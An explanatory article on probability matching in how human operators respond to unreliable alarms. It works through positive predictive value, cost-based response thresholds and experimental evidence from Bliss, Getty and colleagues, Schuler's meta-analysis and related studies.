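# Probability matching in operators' responses to unreliable alarms

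## What is probability matching, and what would the best response to an unreliable alarm be?

Probability matching is the habit of choosing an option about as often as it proves right. Psychologists first described it in people guessing which of two lights would come on, and researchers who study how people work with machines later reported it in people responding to alarms. If a control room alarm is true one time in four, and nothing else on the panel shows which alarms are true, an operator who matches responds to about a quarter of them and ignores the rest.

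Probability matching is hard to justify, although it can look like a reasonable compromise with a poor alarm and groups of people do respond in something like this way on average. When one alarm in four is true, an operator who matches responds to about a quarter of the alarms. Because the operator cannot tell the alarms apart, the ones answered contain the same proportion of true alarms as the ones ignored. If a one-in-four chance of a real problem makes one of these alarms worth answering, it makes all of them worth answering; otherwise, the operator should ignore them all. Which policy is better depends on how harmful it is to miss a real problem compared with responding to a false alarm.

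### Why most alarms are false

The simplest kind of alarm sorts cases into normal and critical. Engineers describe its quality with the hit rate, which is the share of real problems that set it off, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that set it off. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of telling signal from noise, both rates follow from the detector's sensitivity and its criterion. Sensitivity (d') is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average readings with and without a problem. The criterion is the reading above which the alarm goes off. Improving sensitivity usually takes better technology, but anyone with access to the settings can move the criterion. Lowering it catches more problems and produces more false alarms. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues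 give the example of a cook making a stir-fry, who might well want a higher criterion for the smoke alarm.

Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate tells an operator how likely it is that something is wrong now that the alarm has sounded. For that the operator needs the true-alarm rate, the share of alarms that coincide with a real problem, which the literature calls positive predictive value (PPV). Silence has a counterpart, negative predictive value (NPV): the share of "all clear" signals during which there really is no problem. Both depend on the base rate, which is how often the real problem occurs among all the cases monitored. By Bayes' theorem,

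PPV = (hit rate × base rate) / [hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

A set of experiments by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, shows how much the base rate matters. Their participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm checked containers of the finished product, with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4. Suppose 1,000 containers pass and 50 of them are bad, a base rate of 5%. The alarm goes off for 40 of the 50 bad containers, and also for 380 of the 950 good ones. That makes 420 alarms, of which 40 are true, so the true-alarm rate is about 0.10. Now suppose 330 of the 1,000 are bad. The same alarm produces 264 true alarms and 268 false ones, and its true-alarm rate is 0.50. Nobody has touched the device. Manzey and colleagues used five base rates in all:

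| Base rate of bad containers | True-alarm rate (PPV) | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

As problems become rarer, a larger share of alarms are false, and silence becomes a more reliable sign that nothing is wrong. At a base rate of 5%, nine alarms in ten are false, but an operator who hears no alarm can be 98% sure that the container is fine.

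This detector was mediocre (its d' was 1.09), but even a good one has the same difficulty unless problems are fairly common. Suppose a detector catches 99% of problems and goes off for only 1% of harmless cases, and one case in 1,000 is a problem. Among 100,000 cases, the 100 problems set off 99 alarms and the 99,900 harmless cases set off 999, so the true-alarm rate is 9%. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this argument about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system that seldom goes off in harmless cases will give mostly false alarms. Axelsson made the same argument about computer security, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) treats his arithmetic as the starting point for all later work on floods of alerts.

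Figures from working systems agree with the arithmetic. In some air traffic control systems that predict conflicts between aircraft, well over half the alarms may be false (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*). *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites higher rates for hospitals, where 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms are invalid, so only 0.6% to 15% are true. The same paper cites security teams who reported that 83% of their alerts were false.

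Such percentages depend on what counts as a real problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* reports that Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day at one security centre. Only 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, but another 27% came from attempted attacks that failed, and 49% were correct detections of activity that had a legitimate business reason. An analyst looking for break-ins would therefore calculate a much lower true-alarm rate than one logging attempts.

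### Acting on the alarm and trusting the silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) introduced the terms now used for the two ways an operator can depend on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means refraining from action when it is silent. For example, a nurse complies with a monitor by going to the bedside whenever it beeps, and relies on it by staying away when it is quiet. Compliance should depend on the true-alarm rate, and reliance on NPV. The claim that operators match probabilities when responding to alarms is about compliance.

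Operators seldom see an alarm system's hit rate, but they can estimate its true-alarm rate fairly well by experiencing which alarms turn out to be true or false. After 100 practice trials with feedback, participants in a study by Manzey and colleagues gave estimates close to the actual rates, with slight deviations only where the true-alarm rate was very high or very low. When many false alarms make people respond more slowly or less often, researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Probability matching would be one form of it, in which the response rate falls to about the true-alarm rate and stays there.

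### Guessing which light will come on

The term "probability matching" comes from a laboratory task in which a person repeatedly guesses which of two lights will come on. The experimenter draws each outcome at random with a fixed probability, so earlier trials give no clue to the next one. *A Comparison of Three Models of Learning with Probabilistic Cues* (Rogers, 1966) traces the task to a 1939 experiment by Humphreys, in which people said whether they expected a second light to follow a first. Their expectation climbed towards 100% when the second light always followed, but they predicted it about half the time when it followed at random on half the trials.

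Those two conditions cannot distinguish probability matching from always predicting the likelier outcome. At 100% the two strategies are identical, and at 50% every guessing strategy scores the same. In 1951, Grant, Hake and Hornseth added groups at 25% and 75%, where the two strategies differ. By the end of training, each group predicted the light about as often as it came on, although people in the 25% and 75% groups would have been right more often if they had always predicted the likelier outcome.

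The loss is easy to calculate. Let the likelier light come on with probability p, and let a person guess it on a share q of the trials. Since the guesses are unrelated to the outcomes, the expected share of correct guesses is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

When p is above one half, the chance of being right rises linearly with q, so the best q is 1. Someone who always names the likelier light is right with probability p (or 1 − p, if p is below one half). A matcher sets q equal to p and is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.7, the matcher scores 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, against 0.70 for always naming the likelier light. Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, point out that matching violates stochastic dominance, a basic principle of rational choice under which one should prefer the gamble with the better chance of the same prize. In this example,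 each time the matcher names the rarer light, they give up a 70% chance of being paid for a 30% chance.

Some people match probabilities even when they know the odds. In one of their experiments, Koehler and James set out ten pairs of cups, one red and one green in each pair, with a dollar coin under one cup of every pair. They told participants that a ten-sided die, with seven faces of one colour and three of the other, had decided where each coin went. Participants placed all ten guesses and kept the coins they found. They had nothing to learn and no sequence to study, yet a seven-three split was one of the two most common answers, along with ten guesses on the likelier colour.

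How closely people match also depends on how long they have been doing the task. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, paid people for correct choices over 240 trials. Participants whose better option was correct 70% of the time chose it on about 70% of the first 60 trials, but by midway they were choosing it reliably more often than that. Researchers call this over-matching, which means choosing an option more often than it is correct but not every time. In a 1,200-trial experiment by Bourne, which Rogers describes, nearly everyone ended up choosing the likelier option every time. Psychologists still dispute whether matching comes from a quick intuition or from a search for patterns.

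Responding to an alarm can be treated as guessing that it is true. If 25% of alarms are true, a matcher responds to 25% of them and is right 62.5% of the time, whereas ignoring them all would be right 75% of the time. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) looked for matching in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, using alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75% of the time. The opposite pattern is all-or-none responding, which much of the literature calls "extreme responding". Manzey and colleagues counted participants as extreme if they responded to at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%. Anything in between is mixed responding, of which matching is a special case.

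The best response differs between the two tasks because the consequences of errors differ. A wrong guess about a light is equally bad whichever light it was, but ignoring a real fire is much worse than walking to a kitchen where someone has burnt the toast. An operator responding to alarms therefore shouldn't aim to maximise the share of correct decisions.

### The response threshold

When an alarm sounds, the operator's decision can have four outcomes. Write V_hit for the value of responding to a true alarm and V_miss for that of ignoring one. Write V_FA for the value of responding to a false alarm, and V_CR (for "correct rejection") for that of ignoring it. Botzer and colleagues, following Meyer, compare the expected value of the two actions. Responding is better when

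PPV × V_hit + (1 − PPV) × V_FA > PPV × V_miss + (1 − PPV) × V_CR

Moving the true-alarm terms to the left and the false-alarm terms to the right leaves

PPV × (V_hit − V_miss) > (1 − PPV) × (V_CR − V_FA)

The first bracket is what the operator loses by ignoring a true alarm instead of responding to it; call it C_miss. The second is what the operator loses by responding to a false alarm instead of ignoring it; call it C_FA. Solving for PPV gives the response threshold:

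respond to every alarm if PPV > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss), and otherwise to none.

The hit rate, false-alarm rate and base rate affect the best response only by determining the true-alarm rate. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50, as in the simulated chemical plant, where participants gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one. If a missed problem is nine times as bad as a false response, the threshold drops to 0.10, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 0.01. If a false response is nine times as bad as a missed problem, perhaps because responding means shutting down a production line, the threshold rises to 0.90, and an operator should ignore even an alarm that is true 80% of the time.

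Weather forecasters derive the same rule from what they call a cost-loss problem. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, by Roulston and Smith, applies it to Aesop's fable. Running up the hill costs the villagers C whether or not there is a wolf, and staying at home when there is one costs them L. They should run if the probability of a wolf exceeds C/L. (Here C_FA is C and C_miss is L − C, so the two thresholds are identical.) At modern prices, C is $60 (six villagers each losing an hour worth $10) and L is $600 (three sheep at $200 each), so the threshold is 0.1. On these figures it would have paid the villagers to tolerate false alarms up to 90% of the time, but they stopped responding when about two-thirds of the cries had been false.

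The rule assumes that the operator knows the costs, cannot tell one alarm from another, and can respond to them all.

Costs are rarely known outside the laboratory, as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge of their own experiments, but the rule often needs only a rough idea of them. With a true-alarm rate of 0.25, an operator only has to judge whether missing a problem is more or less than three times as bad as responding to a false alarm. The assumption that alarms are indistinguishable fits Manzey and colleagues' examples of a remote smoke detector and a cockpit icing alert, but not operators who have evidence of their own, since they can respond to the likelier alarms and skip the rest. Operators may also lack the capacity to respond to every alarm. The security teams described in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* received an average of 4,484 alerts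 a day and could not act on 67% of them.

### What matching costs over a hundred alarms

Suppose the three assumptions hold and an operator receives 100 alarms with a true-alarm rate of 0.25, so 25 are true and 75 are false. Suppose also that responding to a false alarm carries a penalty of 1 and missing a problem carries a penalty of 9, in arbitrary units.

An operator who responds to all 100 alarms makes 75 false responses and misses no problems, for a total cost of 75. An operator who ignores all 100 misses 25 problems at 9 each, for a total of 225. A matcher responds to 25 alarms, in effect picked at random. On average, 6.25 of these are true and 18.75 are false. The false responses cost 18.75, and the 18.75 true alarms left unanswered cost 168.75. The total is 187.5, two and a half times the cost of responding to every alarm.

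Changing only the cost of a missed problem changes which policy wins:

| Cost of a missed problem | Response threshold | Respond to all | Match | Ignore all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 75 | 56.25 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 75 | 187.5 | 225 |

The true-alarm rate is 0.25 in every row, which is below one half, so an operator who wanted only to be right as often as possible would always ignore the alarm. In the bottom row, that choice has the highest expected loss. In the middle row, the true-alarm rate equals the threshold, so responding and ignoring have the same expected loss. This is the only case in which matching adds no expected loss.

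The expected cost of matching falls between the cost of responding to every alarm and the cost of ignoring every alarm. A matcher responds to a share of alarms equal to the positive predictive value (PPV), the proportion of alarms that are true, and ignores the rest. The expected cost is therefore PPV times the cost of responding to all plus (1 − PPV) times the cost of ignoring all. The lower the PPV, the closer the matcher comes to ignoring everything. Suppose 5 of 100 alarms are true, responding to a false alarm costs 1, and missing a problem costs 99. Responding to all costs 95, ignoring all costs 495, and matching costs 475 on average. People install alarms to catch rare and very costly problems, and for those problems matching is nearly as bad as switching the alarm off.

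Probability matching also performs poorly when judged only by the number of problems caught. A matcher responds to true and false alarms at the same rate, so with a true-alarm rate of 0.25 they respond to only a quarter of the true alarms. If the detector has a hit rate of 0.8, the operator and the alarm together catch only one real problem in five.

Partial compliance also changes the warning threshold a designer should choose. Roulston and Smith calculated the best forecast probability at which to start issuing warnings, assuming that the public's response rate equals that probability. If all forecast probabilities are equally common and protection costs little compared with the loss, the forecaster should wait until the probability reaches about 58%, far above the level at which a fully compliant public would want to be warned. That is close to the 60% that Britain's severe weather service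 used for its early warnings. Roulston and Smith chose this response rule because it was the simplest available, and they describe the real relation between false alarms and compliance as poorly understood.

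## What did the first alarm experiments find?

Research on matching in response to alarms grew out of work on the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, credit that effect to Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist who had worked on false alarms since the 1960s. Breznitz's early studies examined people's fear as something unpleasant and unavoidable approached, and how an earlier false alarm changed that fear. Control-room designers are concerned instead with how many alarms will go unanswered. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect on Alarm Responses*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Central Florida, Bliss (1993) described failure to respond as a recognised problem that was poorly understood and had not been quantified. Bliss set out to establish that the cry-wolf effect existed and to measure it.

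### Bliss's experiment

Bliss recruited 138 students, who alternated between two tasks from the Automated Performance Test System, a battery of performance tests, while alarms interrupted them. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and came in three levels of urgency. Two years later, Bliss published an article in the journal *Ergonomics* with Richard Gilson, who had supervised the dissertation, and John Deaton. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* describes the alarms more fully: they appeared in green, yellow or red, and each colour came with a low-, medium- or high-urgency sound from a civilian aircraft cockpit. The article covers two blocks of a demanding psychomotor task (one that occupies hand and eye together), while the dissertation covers three blocks and both tasks. The two works have the same number of students and the same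 main result, so they almost certainly report one experiment and should count as one piece of evidence.

About 90% of the 138 students matched their response rates to the probability that an alarm was true, and about 10% responded all-or-none. Bliss also found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had statistically significant but modest effects on how often, how fast and how accurately students responded.

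Manzey and colleagues add that the students in the minority responded to every alarm when 75% were true and to none when 25% were. Someone would do this if they wanted to be right as often as possible, or if they thought the two kinds of mistake were equally bad.

### Who counts as a matcher?

Published summaries of the experiment give the 90% figure but not the rule used to sort students into the two groups. The rule matters because the two groups include every student, and people seldom divide so neatly into two types. Picking out the all-or-none responders and calling everyone else a matcher would produce such a split. Manzey and colleagues describe the result more cautiously, writing that most participants used "a sort of" probability matching and that the share of ignored alarms grew as the true-alarm rate fell.

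That looser description fits a good many people who are not matching. Here are four imaginary participants, each of whom works with all three kinds of alarm:

| Participant | Responds when 25% are true | When 50% are true | When 75% are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict matcher | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Cautious responder | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Steady half-responder | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All-or-none responder | 0% | 100% | 100% |

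If "matcher" means anyone who is not all-or-none, the first three qualify, although the cautious responder would not qualify at a true-alarm rate of 75% under the 90% cutoff that later studies used. If it means someone whose response rate falls along with the true-alarm rate, the first two qualify. Only the strict matcher fits the definition of probability matching. These differences affect how many real problems get caught. At a true-alarm rate of 25%, the cautious responder catches 60% of the real problems that set off the alarm, while the strict matcher catches 25%.

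A tighter rule would require each student's response rate to be close to the true-alarm rate, but applying it would take many alarms. Suppose a student hears 40 alarms, half of them true, and decides whether to respond to each by tossing a coin. The student will respond to 20 on average, but anything from 14 to 26 would be unsurprising. A student who tends to respond to 60% of alarms would usually land in that range too. With one session per person, an experimenter can easily distinguish a matcher from someone who responds to every alarm, but hardly from someone inclined to respond slightly more than half the time.

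It also matters whether students knew the true-alarm rate at the start or had to learn it. Manzey and colleagues' definition of matching covers both cases, since operators may go by a rate they have been told or one they have experienced. Suppose a student who has to learn the rate responds to the first 15 of 60 alarms, notices that most were false, and ignores the other 45. If 25% of the alarms were true, the student's overall response rate of 25% looks like perfect matching, even though the student responded to every alarm at first and then to none. The order of the responses would show the difference, because a matcher's responses are scattered through the session and this student's all come at the beginning.

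### What could the students see?

A bigger difficulty is that a perfect operator would also respond at the true-alarm rate. Someone who could tell which alarms were true, and responded to all of those and no others, would make no errors. They would still respond to 25%, 50% and 75% of all alarms in the three conditions, the same rates as a probability matcher.

Telling a matcher from a perfect operator requires looking at true and false alarms separately. When 25% of alarms are true, a matcher responds to a quarter of the true alarms and a quarter of the false ones, whereas a perfect operator responds to all of the true alarms and none of the false ones. Most real cases would fall in between. An operator with a fair idea of which alarms to believe might respond to 60% of the true alarms and 13% of the false ones, which is also about 25% overall. So the 90% figure is evidence of matching only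 to the extent that the students couldn't check the alarms. Bliss's 2003 review found more all-or-none responding in studies that gave participants no validity information, so being able to check does seem to affect how people respond.

The students could see and hear how urgent each alarm was. Urgency doesn't indicate whether an alarm is true unless the experimenter links the two, but it might reasonably change what a student thinks is at stake. Suppose that responding to a false alarm is a loss of 1, and that missing a real problem is a loss of 9 if the alarm is red, 2 if it is yellow and 0.5 if it is green. The student should then respond when the probability that the alarm is true exceeds 0.10 for red, 0.33 for yellow and 0.67 for green. If the three colours are equally common and equally trustworthy, the best policy is to respond only to red when 25% of alarms are true, to red and yellow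 when 50% are, and to all three when 75% are. The overall response rates would be 33%, 67% and 100%. Because these rates rise with the true-alarm rate and stay somewhat above it, they look like a loose form of probability matching, even though the student applies the threshold rule without error.

Bliss's results count against this explanation. If students had sorted alarms by colour, they would have responded to nearly every red alarm and ignored most green ones. Urgency had a modest effect, so it can account for only a small part of the mixed responding.

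### Were the matchers making a mistake?

The response rates alone don't show whether the 14 or so all-or-none students chose the better policy, because that depends on how bad it is to miss a problem compared with responding to a false alarm. In a laboratory, the experimenter determines how bad each mistake is. If missing a problem is more than three times as bad as responding to a false alarm, students should respond to every alarm in all three conditions. If it is less than a third as bad, they should ignore every alarm. Between those ratios, they should ignore every alarm in one or two of the conditions and respond to every alarm in the rest.

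If the costs were the same in all three conditions and operators could not tell true alarms from false ones, no costs would make 25%, 50% and 75% the best set of response rates. Matching is harmless only when the true-alarm rate equals the threshold, which can happen in at most one of the three conditions.

Matching is a minor inefficiency if ignoring a true alarm and responding to a false one carry the same penalty, but a serious failure if ignoring a true alarm carries a much larger one. Suppose there are 100 alarms in each condition and each mistake of either kind carries a penalty of 1. The best policy gives a penalty of 25 when a quarter of the alarms are true, 50 when half are, and 25 when three-quarters are, for a total of 100. Matching gives 37.5, 50 and 37.5, for a total of 125. A student busy with a demanding task might not notice or care about a difference of that size. If the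 penalty for a missed problem is 9, however, responding to every alarm gives a total of 150 over the three conditions, while matching gives 625.

### A step in response times

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) reported an experiment that did have payoffs in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, published the same year as the *Ergonomics* article. Participants worked on a background tracking task while warnings occasionally came up. Their bonuses and penalties depended on both how accurately they tracked and how quickly they responded to warnings, so every warning created a conflict between the two tasks. Getty and colleagues varied the true-alarm rate and measured how long people took to respond.

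People responded quickly at high true-alarm rates and mostly slowly at low ones. According to Manzey and colleagues, quick responses predominated at true-alarm rates of 0.39 and above, and participants clearly shifted to slow responses at 0.25, the lowest rate in the experiment. This is a cry-wolf effect, as in Bliss's study, but Getty and colleagues concluded that their participants' strategies were "essentially optimal" for the costs and benefits they faced.

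It is easy to see why a good strategy would produce a step. In a simplified version of the task, dropping the tracking to respond at once costs c points, whether or not the warning is true. If it is true, the quick response earns b points that a slow one would not. Responding at once is worthwhile when

true-alarm rate × b > c, that is, when the true-alarm rate is above c/b.

The best policy is to finish the current task first when the true-alarm rate is below c/b, and to respond to every warning immediately when it is above c/b. A small rise in the rate changes the best policy only if it crosses c/b. One would expect a step between 0.25 and 0.39 if b were between 2.6 and 4 times c.

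A person who matched would respond quickly to a share of warnings equal to the true-alarm rate, so quick responses would rise from 25% to 39% between the two conditions but remain a minority in both. The result at 0.25 doesn't help to choose between the two accounts, because both predict mostly slow responses there. The result at 0.39 does help, because most responses were quick, whereas matching predicts about three slow responses for every two quick ones.

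A looser kind of matching could still be consistent with this. If people respond quickly somewhat more often than warnings prove true, they might be quick 55% of the time at 0.39 and 40% of the time at 0.25, which would also turn a majority of quick responses into a minority. But that change would be gentle, and Manzey and colleagues describe a clear shift. A better test would keep the true-alarm rate fixed and change the bonuses. If people are using a threshold, it should move with the bonuses, and someone who had been responding slowly at 0.25 should speed up once a quick response to a true warning earns enough. A matcher should respond as before, because matching depends only on the true-alarm rate.

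Response times were also bimodal at middle-to-low true-alarm rates, meaning that they clustered around two values, one short and one long, with few in between. The two clusters suggest that people chose between dropping the tracking task and carrying on with it. If false alarms had just made people sluggish, the whole distribution would have shifted towards longer times and kept a single peak. But the pooled times would look the same whether each person responded quickly to some warnings and slowly to others, which is mixed responding, or some people responded quickly to nearly all warnings and others slowly to nearly all, because they judged the odds or the stakes differently.

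Bliss's main result concerns whether people responded, while Getty and colleagues measured how soon, so the two experiments do not flatly contradict each other. An operator who eventually responds to every warning has a response rate of 100% but may still show a strong cry-wolf effect in their response times. Getty and colleagues also called their experiment preliminary, and the case for a step rests largely on two neighbouring true-alarm rates. Their experiment is still the stronger evidence on whether people respond sensibly to unreliable warnings, because they set the payoffs and could compare people's choices with the ones that would have earned the most.

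### One true alarm in twenty

Aviation officials had reason to care which pattern was right. According to Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), cockpit warnings produced so many false alarms that officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly. The Federal Aviation Administration had already ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because they badly distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. Buyers of cockpit warning systems made the problem worse by commonly specifying a high hit rate without mentioning the false-alarm rate, and manufacturers went along with this.

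The two accounts imply different answers to the officials' question. One true alarm in 20 is a true-alarm rate of 0.05, so pilots who matched would respond promptly to about one warning in 20, however grave the danger. Pilots who used a threshold would respond promptly to every warning as long as they thought a missed danger was more than 19 times as bad as a needless response. A collision easily meets that condition, but needless responses also cause problems in aviation. Swets and colleagues note that a single aircraft circling the field after a wind-shear alarm can put extra strain on controllers at a busy airport for several hours.

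Their most extreme example is a detector for plastic explosives in luggage, with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. In normal operation it would have given an estimated 5 million false alarms for each true one. Under the threshold rule, staff should still search every flagged bag if missing a bomb is more than 5 million times as bad as a needless search. If a search costs $10, the break-even cost of a missed bomb is $50 million, and losing a full airliner is worse than that. Staff who matched would search one flagged bag in 5 million and would almost certainly let the bomb through.

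The lowest true-alarm rate in both experiments was 0.25, five times the rate the aviation officials were asking about.

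## Do response rates follow the true-alarm rate in other tasks and in real workplaces?

Later experimenters used other tasks and tested true-alarm rates below 0.25 (Manzey and colleagues went down to 0.10). Schuler's (2024) University of Michigan doctoral dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, statistically combined the results of 22 studies in a meta-analysis. The search covered work published between January 1996 and June 2021, which excludes the 1995 articles by Bliss and colleagues and by Getty and colleagues, so the pooled result is a separate test of their findings.

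The search found 25,823 records in six digital libraries, and 20,485 remained after Schuler removed duplicates. Most of them did not describe experiments on people. To qualify, a study had to give participants at least two tasks at once and an aid that reported, sometimes wrongly, whether a problem was present. Participants also had to be free to follow the aid, ignore it or check it. Nineteen articles met these conditions and reported enough numbers to use, and their reference lists led to three more. Where an article showed its results only in a graph, Schuler estimated the values from the graph.

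Schuler distinguished three responses to an alarm. Blind compliance means acting on the alarm without checking the validity information, which is the evidence of whether the alarm is true. Cross-checking means looking at that evidence first. "Agreement" means acting on the alarm in studies where researchers did not record whether people had checked the evidence.

| Response to an alarm | Articles | Data points | Average rate | Slope against PPV |
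|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind compliance | 12 | 93 | 44% | 0.74 |
| Cross-checking | 3 | 21 | 59% | −0.52 |
| Agreement | 3 | 15 | 74% | 0.81 |

Where the true-alarm rate was 10 percentage points higher, blind compliance (acting on an alarm without checking) was on average 7.4 points higher, and people checked less. People responded to silence in a similar way. Across 82 data points from nine articles, blind reliance (accepting an "all clear" without checking) rose by 8.9 points for each 10-point increase in negative predictive value, the share of "all clears" that are correct. The difference between 7.4 and 8.9 points could easily be due to chance.

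### What a slope of 0.74 can show

If people matched exactly, a graph of response rate against true-alarm rate would be a straight line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Schuler gives a t-value of 9.16 for the compliance slope, which implies a standard error of about 0.08 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.90. This is good evidence that people respond less often as the true-alarm rate falls. But the interval excludes 1, so blind compliance changed less steeply than matching requires. The reliance slope is much less certain, with an interval of about 0.41 to 1.37, which includes 1 but also many slopes too far from 1 to count as matching.

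Schuler does not report the intercept, so we can't tell from the slope whether people responded more or less often than alarms proved true. With a slope of 0.74 and an intercept of 0, people would respond to 15% of alarms when 20% are true and to 59% when 80% are. With an intercept of 0.26, they would respond to 41% and 85%, which is more often than under probability matching, as it would be at every true-alarm rate below 100%.

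The figure of 0.74 is also an average over experiments that differed. The best-fitting model gave each article its own slope, and response rates rose steeply with the true-alarm rate in some experiments and gently in others. The data points describe groups rather than individuals, and a group's response rate can rise smoothly even if each member responds to all alarms or to none, as long as members switch from none to all at different true-alarm rates.

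Another difficulty is that blind compliance is only part of the response rate. Suppose half of all alarms are true, and a participant acts on 40% of alarms without checking and checks the other 60%. Half of the checked alarms turn out to be true, and the participant acts on those too, which adds another 30%. Blind compliance is therefore 40%, but the response rate is 70%.

Agreement includes responses made after checking, but it can mislead in the other direction by making people look like matchers when they are not. Schuler warns that participants who can always see the truth will agree with a good aid more often than with a poor one because the good aid is right more often. The slope of 0.81 could therefore come partly from people who, like the perfect operator, knew exactly which alarms to believe.

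### Students who could look for themselves

Schuler also ran an experiment that recorded checking separately, so we can see how much difference checking makes. Each of 125 students completed 100 ten-second trials as the operator of a simulated drone. They used a joystick to hold a drifting circle over a cross-hair, while an automated aid announced whether a person was visible in any of four surveillance images. To look at the images, students had to leave the tracking display, which interrupted their tracking and took half a second per switch. The images were always accurate. Nobody told the students how reliable the aid was, but they learned after every trial whether they had been right.

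Schuler divided the students into five groups of 25, each with a different true-alarm rate. The table shows each group's average behaviour over the last 25 trials. The final column is an estimate calculated from the other figures, assuming that students who looked at the images always acted on true alarms and never on false ones. This assumption is nearly right, because the accuracy Schuler recorded is only three to five percentage points lower than it implies.

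| True-alarm rate | Accepted without checking | Rejected without checking | Checked | Estimated share of all alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 6% | 36% | 59% | 17% |
| 0.33 | 18% | 28% | 54% | 36% |
| 0.46 | 29% | 5% | 65% | 59% |
| 0.57 | 53% | 7% | 40% | 76% |
| 0.67 | 54% | 2% | 44% | 83% |

Students in the group with the least reliable alarms checked most alarms and dismissed most of those they didn't check. They acted on about 17% of alarms, and 18% were true, so the response rate alone would have suggested almost perfect matching. In the three groups with the most reliable alarms, students acted on far more alarms than were true.

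The alarms that students did not check are a fairer test of matching. Students accepted about 14%, 39%, 85%, 88% and 96% of these alarms at true-alarm rates of 0.18, 0.33, 0.46, 0.57 and 0.67, respectively. Matching predicts that the acceptance rate equals the true-alarm rate. The two lowest groups are close to that, but the jump in acceptance between 0.33 and 0.46 looks more like the step that Getty and colleagues found in response times. The jump is also a little below 0.50, the threshold Schuler calculated for students choosing between accepting and rejecting an alarm without checking it.

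At a true-alarm rate of 0.46, students left only about a third of alarms unchecked, so the 85% comes mainly from those who had largely stopped checking. These students may have trusted the aid more than the others did, which is a reason for caution about the jump.

Students' responses also changed with practice. In the first 25 trials, students in every group accepted at least three-quarters of the alarms they didn't check, whether 18% or 67% were true. They seem to have trusted the aid at first and then learned when not to. An average over the whole session would include that early trust, so acceptance would appear to depend less on the true-alarm rate than it did by the end.

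### Gauges, traffic displays and spoken replies

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 undergraduates track a moving target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, so checking an alarm took some work. The students had to combine the positions of a bar and a needle to get a reading, then decide whether it lay within a permitted range that changed on every trial. A quarter of them had no aid. The others had one that was meant to alert them when the reading went out of range, and it was either perfect, prone to misses or prone to false alarms.

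The aid that was prone to false alarms gave 40 true alarms and 32 false ones, a true-alarm rate of 0.56. Students reported a fault after 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. Overall, they responded to 67% of alarms, 11 points above the true-alarm rate. Students who matched would have responded to 56% of each kind. These students responded more often to true alarms because they were reading the gauge, though they sometimes misread it.

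They also took longer to report the fault after a true alarm, averaging 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds for students whose aid never made mistakes and 0.91 seconds on the same trials for students with no aid. This strong cry-wolf effect on speed appeared even though they still responded to nearly every true alarm. Dixon and colleagues thought they spent the extra time double-checking the gauge. A fault lasted at least 18 seconds unless the student reported it, so taking another second or so to be surer had little downside.

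Simulated flight provides less evidence. Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to keep an aircraft steady while watching a small traffic display for other aircraft that would come within three miles. A ring on the display marked the three-mile limit, so pilots could judge each conflict for themselves. Among 80 passing aircraft, the simple two-state alert in the first experiment went off for 36 real conflicts and 10 harmless aircraft, a true-alarm rate of 0.78. In the second experiment, the alert had a lower criterion and went off for 42 real conflicts and 16 harmless aircraft.

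Compliance fell with the lower criterion, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. But the true-alarm rate dropped only six points, to 0.72, so matching predicts an equally small fall in the response rate. Wickens and Colcombe mainly measured how fast and how accurately pilots identified conflicts, and neither measure can be compared directly with the true-alarm rate to test for matching.

Some experiments used a single true-alarm rate, so they cannot show whether responses follow it. However, one of them found that the way people respond can affect how many alarms they answer, even when the true-alarm rate stays the same. In *Alarm Reaction Patterns by Pilots as a Function of Reaction Modality*, Bliss (1997) gave 24 pilots tracking and monitoring tasks along with alarms that were true 75% of the time. The pilots answered alarms by pressing keys in one session and by speaking in another. They were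 faster with the keys but responded to more alarms when they could speak.

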